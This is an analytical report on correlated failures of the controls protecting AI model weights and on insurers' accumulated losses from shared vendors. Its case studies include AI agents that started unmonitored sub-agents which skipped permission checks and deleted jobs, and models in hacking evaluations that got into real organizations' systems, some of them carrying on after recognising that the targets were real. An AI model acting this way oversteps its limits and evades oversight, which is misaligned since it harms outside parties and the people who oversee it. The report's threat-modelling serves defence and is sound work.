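The last row is attractive because it changes only who can operate an existing control. For example, staff could approve access to the weights from a device that does not accept the company's ordinary sign-ins. By contrast, making the four dependent controls twice as good at stopping attackers who have not compromised the provider would reduce the risk by only 0.3 percent in the original network and 9 percent against the stronger attacker. Much ordinary security work makes this kind of improvement, and it is still worth doing because most attackers never come close to compromising the provider.

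A better-protected provider looks about as good as an outside control if the company can make compromise of the provider ten times less likely. It may not be able to, because a company that buys its sign-on service can protect its own administrators and tokens but cannot fix a flaw inside the service. Against the stronger attacker, even a provider that was never compromised would leave a 0.0024 chance of theft from separate failures.

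Some of Anthropic's recent changes resemble the better rows. Anthropic reports that since April 2026 it has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, so there are fewer tokens worth stealing. It has also retired shared internal services and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. This block counts as a control outside the provider if a small group has to change its rules in person. If any cloud administrator can change them after signing in as usual, the block still depends on the provider. The company also now requires internal services to verify each other's identity, which should slow an intruder down but adds a dependency on whatever issues those identities.

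Isolated networks would be the clearest case of a control outside the provider. In 2024 RAND listed them among measures that might take around five years to develop, along with hardware that holds the weights and lets users run the model without reading the file. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to learn how much that security would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had put less effort into the matching physical security. An isolated network that still accepted sign-ins from the main provider would keep out many intruders, but it would still depend on that provider, so the arrow in the diagram would remain.

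### Insiders and the build system

Approved access is another possible shared cause of failure, besides the identity provider. An engineer who has it passes the first two controls with certainty. If release approval, monitoring and the limit on outgoing data each fail independently with probability 0.1, the engineer succeeds with probability 0.001. This is 100 times the estimate from multiplying all the controls' failure probabilities. It is slightly less than the Bayesian network's 0.0013 for the average attack, because someone who has compromised the identity provider gets past more controls than the engineer does.

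An attack by an employee who administers the provider has a 0.066 probability of success, about 50 times the average, because the provider is compromised from the start. Adding one such attack for every 100 already in the model would raise the risk by half. An administrator who could also lift the limit on outgoing data would be even more likely to succeed. Anthropic places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its protections for weights and defines them broadly, as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access.

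AI agents complicate the estimate because they work with employees' permissions and outnumber the employees. In an incident from the August report, as recounted on rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Permission checks and monitoring were both missing at the same time, for an actor that already had inside access.

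A build system is the software that turns source code into the programs a company runs. If release approval, monitoring and the limit on outgoing data all run on software from one build system, someone who tampers with that system can weaken all three. Anthropic lists attacks on build systems among the threats to its weights and describes checking digital signatures on its own build system's output.

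Suppose an attacker compromises the build system in 0.5 percent of attacks, independently of the identity provider, and each of these three controls then fails with probability 0.9. Release approval and monitoring now have two parents, and each fails with probability 0.9 if at least one parent is compromised. If every control's marginal failure probability stays at 0.1, the probability of joint failure rises by only about 2 percent, because an attacker who has compromised only the build system still has to get past sign-in and access approval.

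In many companies, the provider probably also controls access to the build system. If an attacker who has compromised the provider goes on to compromise the build system half the time, the probability of joint failure rises to 0.0065, almost five times the original figure, and the dependence ratio is 650. The thief can now reach the limit on outgoing data in two steps, through the provider and then the build system, even though that control seemed to be outside the provider. Checking whether a control is independent therefore requires following the network's arrows back further than the control's own sign-in page.

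### Measuring the inputs

The network's structure is the easiest part to establish. For each control, a security team can record how people sign in to use it, how they sign in to change it, and which system builds and updates its software. The records should include exceptions, since a control that protects nine systems out of ten leaves the tenth unprotected. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them. A search for settings that affect two controls at once might have found the one that disabled both the biological filters and their alerts.

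The company can estimate the probability that a control fails after a compromise by giving testers valid tokens and recording how far they get. It doesn't need many tests, because testers should succeed often. If they defeated all four dependent controls in 13 of 20 attempts, and the attempts were reasonably different from one another, the 95 percent interval for the true rate would run from about 0.43 to 0.82, a range of less than a factor of two.

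The same testers could try to lift the limit on outgoing data with an administrator's token, which would show whether the fifth control is outside the provider. Outsiders can do some of this testing. According to rud.is, an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Those findings don't give a failure rate, but the company could calculate one by repeating such tests and counting the attempts that monitoring missed.

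The probability of compromising the provider is the hardest input to measure. If 50 realistic attempts all failed, the company could be 95 percent confident only that the probability was below about 6 percent. Showing that it was below 1 in 6,600 would take nearly 20,000 failed attempts, and the tests would not cover a flaw nobody knew about. Incidents at the provider's other customers help somewhat, but reports of them rarely include the number of attacks that failed.

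The company would have to ask experts for a range for the probability that each attacker tier compromises the provider, and carry that range through to the final estimate. With the original network, provider probabilities from 0.001 to 0.05 give a risk of theft between about 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 300 per attack. The 20 tests with valid tokens would leave less than a twofold uncertainty about what happens after a compromise, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be about how often attackers compromise the provider.

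## Accumulated losses from shared cloud, security and testing vendors

An identity provider's failure can defeat several controls at one AI developer and harm thousands of other customers on the same day. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of losses across many firms from one event at a provider or product they share. Academic papers often call this systemic risk, which *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber* (2018) describes as many firms making claims because of the same event.

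A Bayesian network for accumulation looks like the one for the five controls, except that the arrows run from the provider to separate firms. A thief needs all five controls to fail, so dependence between them makes theft more likely. With accumulation, each firm has its own loss, so dependence does not change the expected number of losses, which is the sum of the firms' individual probabilities. It changes only how the losses are spread over the years.

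### Ten losses a year or 800 at once

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of a loss in any year, so it expects ten losses a year. In one version of the example, the firms' losses are independent. In the other, a shared provider fails with probability 0.005 a year, and each failure causes a loss at 80 percent of the firms. The provider then contributes 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 to each firm's annual probability of loss, and other causes contribute the remaining 0.006.

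| | Independent firms | Shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses a year | 10 | 10 |
| Losses in a median year | 10 | 6 |
| One-in-50-year losses | 17 | 12 |
| One-in-200-year losses | 19 | About 800 |

Because the shared provider rarely fails, claims in most years understate the firms' risk. An insurer with ten years of claims would have a 95 percent chance of never having seen the provider fail, and would then probably estimate each firm's risk at nearer 0.6 percent than 1 percent.

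Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 independent firms, the one-in-200-year figure is about 127, or 1.3 percent of the firms, down from 1.9 percent. With the shared provider it is about 8,000, still 80 percent. A firm calculating only its own risk would not detect the effect of the shared provider, because its chance of a loss is 1 percent in both versions.

The one-in-200-year figure matters because European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year that bad, but it is a fragile measure for this kind of risk. If the provider failed once in 250 years instead of once in 200, and each firm's total risk stayed at 1 percent, the figure would drop from about 800 to about 16. The possible catastrophe would be the same size and almost as likely, but slightly too rare for the figure to capture.

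### Correlation within a firm and across firms

Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished correlation between systems inside a firm from correlation between firms in an insurer's portfolio. Earlier work on insurance had tended to combine the two. A dishonest employee may damage many systems at one company without affecting any other, so insider attacks have high correlation within firms and low correlation across them. A computer worm that spreads through a common operating system has high correlation both within and across firms.

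Böhme and Kataria concluded that insurance works best for risks that are highly correlated within a firm but weakly correlated across firms. Correlation within a firm makes it more willing to buy insurance, because one bad event could ruin it, while correlation across firms makes insurers less willing to sell.

By this reasoning, an AI developer could more easily insure against a rogue administrator of its own identity provider than against a flaw in the provider's product. Both would defeat several of the five controls, but only the flaw would bring claims from the provider's other customers too. (Whether any policy would cover the full value of stolen model weights is another matter.)

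### Dependency maps, common shocks and copulas

An insurer first needs to know which policyholders use which providers. Public internet records often show who hosts a company's website and email, and questionnaires can add more. The resulting table of firms and providers is in effect a list of the arrows in a Bayesian network.

A common-shock model attaches probabilities to that table. If other causes produce a loss at a firm with probability q, provider k fails with probability cₖ, and the failure reaches the firm with probability aₖ, then

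P(firm has a loss) = 1 − (1 − q) × the product of (1 − cₖaₖ) for all providers it uses

For one firm this is a noisy-OR table. The shock becomes common when the insurer simulates the whole portfolio, because the program samples whether provider k fails once per simulated year and applies the result to every customer. The beta-factor model from nuclear engineering is a simple common-shock model in which a = 1.

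An insurer that can't identify the shared causes can use a copula to impose a chosen amount of correlation. Böhme and Kataria used the t copula for correlation across firms because it allows extreme losses to coincide more often than a copula based on the normal distribution does. The choice of copula can matter as much as the amount of correlation. In the example with the shared provider, phi between any two firms is about 0.32. A copula based on the normal distribution can reproduce this phi and every firm's 1 percent risk exactly, but it gives about 430 losses for a one-in-200-year event instead of 800, and about 140 for a one-in-50-year event instead of 12. An insurer using it would hold too little capital for the catastrophe and overestimate losses in moderately bad years.

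Commercial models from companies such as CyberCube and Moody's combine dependency data with large sets of simulated events. They are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how they handle correlation. In one published model, the 2025 attack-graph pricing model by Zhang, Xu and Zhao, all the insured companies share two entry flaws.

### The Lloyd's cloud outage scenario

A scenario analysis estimates the damage a particular event would cause, without estimating its probability. The insurance market Lloyd's and the modeling company AIR Worldwide published one in *Cloud Down* (2018). According to its announcement, *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* (2018), the analysis covered 12.4 million US organizations and found that they could lose $15 billion if a leading cloud provider were down for at least three days.

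Insurance Journal (2018) reported that an outage of three to six days at one of the top three providers would cause total losses of $5.3 billion to $19 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion. The cause could be an attack, lightning, a bomb or human error, as long as it completely disrupted service to all the provider's customers.

An insurer can use this to estimate how much money it might need, but not how often. With the example's invented failure probability of 0.005, the average insured cost would be about $6 million to $18 million a year. Insurers could easily collect that in premiums, but they would still need billions available in the year the outage happened.

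### CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare

Three large outages since then allow a partial check. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

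The $5.4 billion is close to the bottom of the Lloyd's range, but it does not confirm the scenario, because CrowdStrike sells security software and no cloud provider went offline. An insurer whose map listed only cloud providers would have missed the event. The software that failed was also a security control that many companies had bought to reduce their cyber risk.

The October 20, 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, was closer to the Lloyd's scenario. A fault in the automated system that updates AWS's internet addresses disrupted its Northern Virginia region, and full recovery took about 15 hours. CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. The upper figure is about half the lowest insured loss in the Lloyd's scenario, which seems reasonable because the outage was several times shorter and centered on one region.

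Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed on November 18, 2025 after a database change produced an oversized configuration file. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Policies that cover lost business commonly start to pay only after a waiting period of around eight to twelve hours, so many customers could have lost money without having a claim. Accumulated insured loss can therefore be much smaller than accumulated economic loss.

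This evidence tests the models only weakly. Companies that model or insure such losses made the CrowdStrike and AWS estimates soon after the events, and the estimates were not totals of paid claims. The top of the AWS range is also 15 times the bottom, even though the outage had already happened and Amazon had explained its cause.

A few short outages also do not show how likely a long one is. It would take about 600 provider-years without a three-day failure to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly probability of one is below 0.005. Cloud computing has not existed long enough to provide that record.

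### The Irregular incidents

AI developers also share suppliers that an insurer might not think to map. Irregular, a security company, tests unreleased models for several leading developers by giving the models hacking exercises in simulated networks. In 2026, four of these developers disclosed that their models had left the simulation and gained access to real organizations' systems.

Their own statements, and Irregular's, are enough to sort out most of what had a common cause.

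| Disclosure in 2026 | What it covered | Unintended internet access at Irregular? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 21 | Intrusion at Hugging Face | No |
| Anthropic, July 30 | Three incidents | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 4 | One website | Yes |
| Meta, August 5 | One company | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, August | 19 unsanctioned actions | No, the institute had allowed internet access |
| Google, September 18 | Three companies | Yes |

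Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the developer had told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. OpenAI (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment". A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular called the Meta case the "exact same" issue as Anthropic's. An Irregular spokesperson confirmed the Google case to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

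Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It happened during an exercise by the same testing partner and also involved a misconfigured connection. The problem had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months, until July.

Accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion differ. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) lists it among the breaches it attributes to Irregular's testing. OpenAI, however, states that the Irregular incident was separate from Hugging Face, and Anthropic also contrasts the two, since its own models had found a connection already open. Robinson's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) places the Hugging Face case in OpenAI's own test environment, which gave the models no direct internet access. The primary statements deserve more weight, so the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't belong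 with the others. Robinson also warns against reading the various cases as one escape repeated. That is right for Hugging Face and the UK institute, but the cases at Irregular did share a cause.

### One cause and several losses

Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the disclosures from July 30 onward all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, replied that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident.

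Accumulation models make the same distinction as Woodward. These disclosures are one observation of how often a testing company fails, and an analyst who counted them as four independent failures would overstate the frequency. But an estimate of how far a failure spreads has to include at least four affected customers, because counting one incident would hide the accumulation. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the developers disclosed separately over seven weeks, which made one supplier's problem look like a series of unrelated breakouts.

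Irregular attributes the issue to a single exercise, in which the invented target company happened to share its name with a real website. But Anthropic says its first three incidents each came from a different exercise, so the shared name can explain only one of them. The open connection is more likely to be the shared cause. The number of victims still can't be determined, because Irregular says several models reached the same real website, and adding up the developers' figures could count it more than once.

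A misconfiguration like this doesn't always produce a loss. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The models' behavior also mattered. Google says its model stopped each time it recognized a real company, while one of Anthropic's carried on. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later concluded that some of its models had reasoned in a biased and reckless way about whether the targets were real. In a Bayesian network, the open connection would be the common parent, and each model's tendency to stop would be a separate parent for that developer's losses.

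The developers' usual safeguards were off at the same time, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. This one decision removed several layers of protection at every developer and left Irregular's network settings as the main containment.

These incidents harmed outside organizations and are not evidence that anyone could have stolen model weights. Anthropic ran its evaluations on infrastructure that had no access to its sensitive internal systems, and Irregular reports no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems.

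### LiteLLM and the security scanner

The first of LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026, in March, began at a company that many of its users had probably never considered. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for flaws. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), an attacker had compromised Trivy and used it to insert malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM. Those versions were available for about 40 minutes and exposed cloud keys, access tokens and AI providers' keys. (The October compromise had a different cause, the master key that LiteLLM had failed to revoke.)

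A company that didn't use Trivy could still have been affected if it used LiteLLM, or another program that used LiteLLM. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack reached 2,500 organizations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines, but warns that these figures are a reconstruction of exposure and need independent verification. To estimate losses from them, an insurer would still have to estimate how many of those organizations had secrets stolen and how many thefts led to damage.

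LiteLLM added Trivy, itself a security control, to its build system to reduce the risk of releasing flawed software, but the scanner became a new parent node for everything LiteLLM released. CrowdStrike's security product was likewise a parent node for the systems its update disrupted, though nobody intended that failure. An estimate that credits a security product with stopping attacks should therefore include some probability that attackers get in through it.

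### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI runs open AI models for other companies. On October 6, 2026, it found that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the public statements of Fireworks and three customers that each traced an incident to the company.

| Customer | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' license data in cloud storage that Uber had built for the vendor |
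| Cursor, a coding tool | Records of coding agents' work, which contained further credentials |
| Notion, a workspace app | Transcripts of conversations with its AI |

David notes that none of the statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. An accumulation model would still link the three, because each customer had entrusted data or access to the same company.

The breach at Uber was also a joint failure of controls. The attacker used the vendor's valid credentials, so the access check passed, and Uber's alerts never fired. The same event can therefore cause both accumulated losses across firms and joint failure within a firm, because a vendor's stolen credential reaches many customers and, at each one, may defeat every control that treats it as valid.

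Credentials in the stolen records led to a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours on October 29. This exposed Cursor's own users to an attack that had started two companies away. A model that counts only direct customers would leave those users out.

How quickly Fireworks notified its customers affected the damage. The attacker reached Uber's data on October 7. Fireworks warned Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connections. Fireworks did not notify Notion until November 2. A common-shock model that treats a provider's failure as a single moment would leave out this difference, even though the customers notified last are exposed the longest.

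### Hidden subcontractors

On October 24 the attacker got into Fireworks' development machines by another route, through a cloud provider that hosted them. The provider had suffered its own security incident the day before. A customer could have examined Fireworks' security carefully and still not known that this provider mattered. LiteLLM's users could have missed the importance of Trivy in the same way.

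Hidden subcontractors cause the most trouble when they connect vendors that look separate. Suppose the 800 firms that depend on one provider in the earlier example are instead split equally among four vendors. Each vendor fails with probability 0.005 a year, and its failure affects all its customers. In the last row of the table, the four vendors share a hidden subcontractor. It fails with probability 0.001 a year, which makes all four vendors fail, and each vendor also fails separately with probability 0.004 a year.

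| Arrangement | Chance of any provider failure in a year | Chance that all 800 firms are hit at once |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Four independent providers | 2.0% | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Four providers with one subcontractor | 1.7% | About 1 in 1,000 |

The expected number of losses from provider failures is about four a year in every row. Spreading the firms across providers makes failures more frequent but usually limits each one to 200 firms, which an insurer would much prefer. The hidden subcontractor hardly changes the ordinary figures but raises the probability of the worst event by a factor of more than a million. Like a residual β for pumps, it sets a minimum risk that adding vendors can't reduce.

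### When spreading vendors helps

Something that helps an insurer may not help an individual customer. For an AI developer, the effect depends on whether one vendor can replace another or whether each holds something worth stealing.

A company that can switch automatically between two cloud providers, and needs only one to stay online, would lose service only if both failed. If each had a 0.005 probability of failing in a year, independently of the other, the probability of both failing would be 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000. A shared subcontractor like the one in the table would raise that to about 1 in 1,000, so the second provider would reduce the risk about fivefold instead of 200-fold. In practice, the switching software could also fail.

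If both providers hold a copy of the model weights, a thief needs to break into only one, as in the earlier rule about routes to the weights. The probability of theft through a provider therefore rises from 0.005 to about 0.01. Spreading weights across more clouds may protect a developer against outages but make theft easier, so a developer worried mainly about theft should keep few copies.

Testing companies are closer to the second case, since any one of them could let a model out. More testers would have limited how many developers a mistake at Irregular could affect, but the UK AI Security Institute's experience suggests that the testers would not have failed independently. The institute also recorded unsanctioned actions on the internet in July. The cause was different, because it had deliberately switched on internet access and had not clearly told the models how they could use it.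 But both organisations were testing strong models, some of them the same, without the usual filters.

The one advantage of a single tester is that a repair reaches every developer that uses it. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, found the problem within two days and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. With four separate testers, three of the developers might have taken much longer to look for the problem.

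Limiting what a vendor can reach seems more dependable than using more vendors. David recommends restricting each key to particular data and network locations, sending vendors as little data as possible, and practicing how to cut a vendor off quickly. In a common-shock model, these measures lower *a*, the chance that a provider's failure reaches the firm. Halving *a* halves the expected loss from that provider, even if the firm doesn't know about the provider's subcontractors. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

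How far a shared vendor's failure can expose its customers' model weights depends on what the vendor does. Irregular's failure apparently could not have exposed Anthropic's weights, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure. A company that hosts models can't be separated from the weights in this way, since it needs them to run the models. In the Fireworks breach, the attacker reached incomplete model weights belonging to a limited number of customers.
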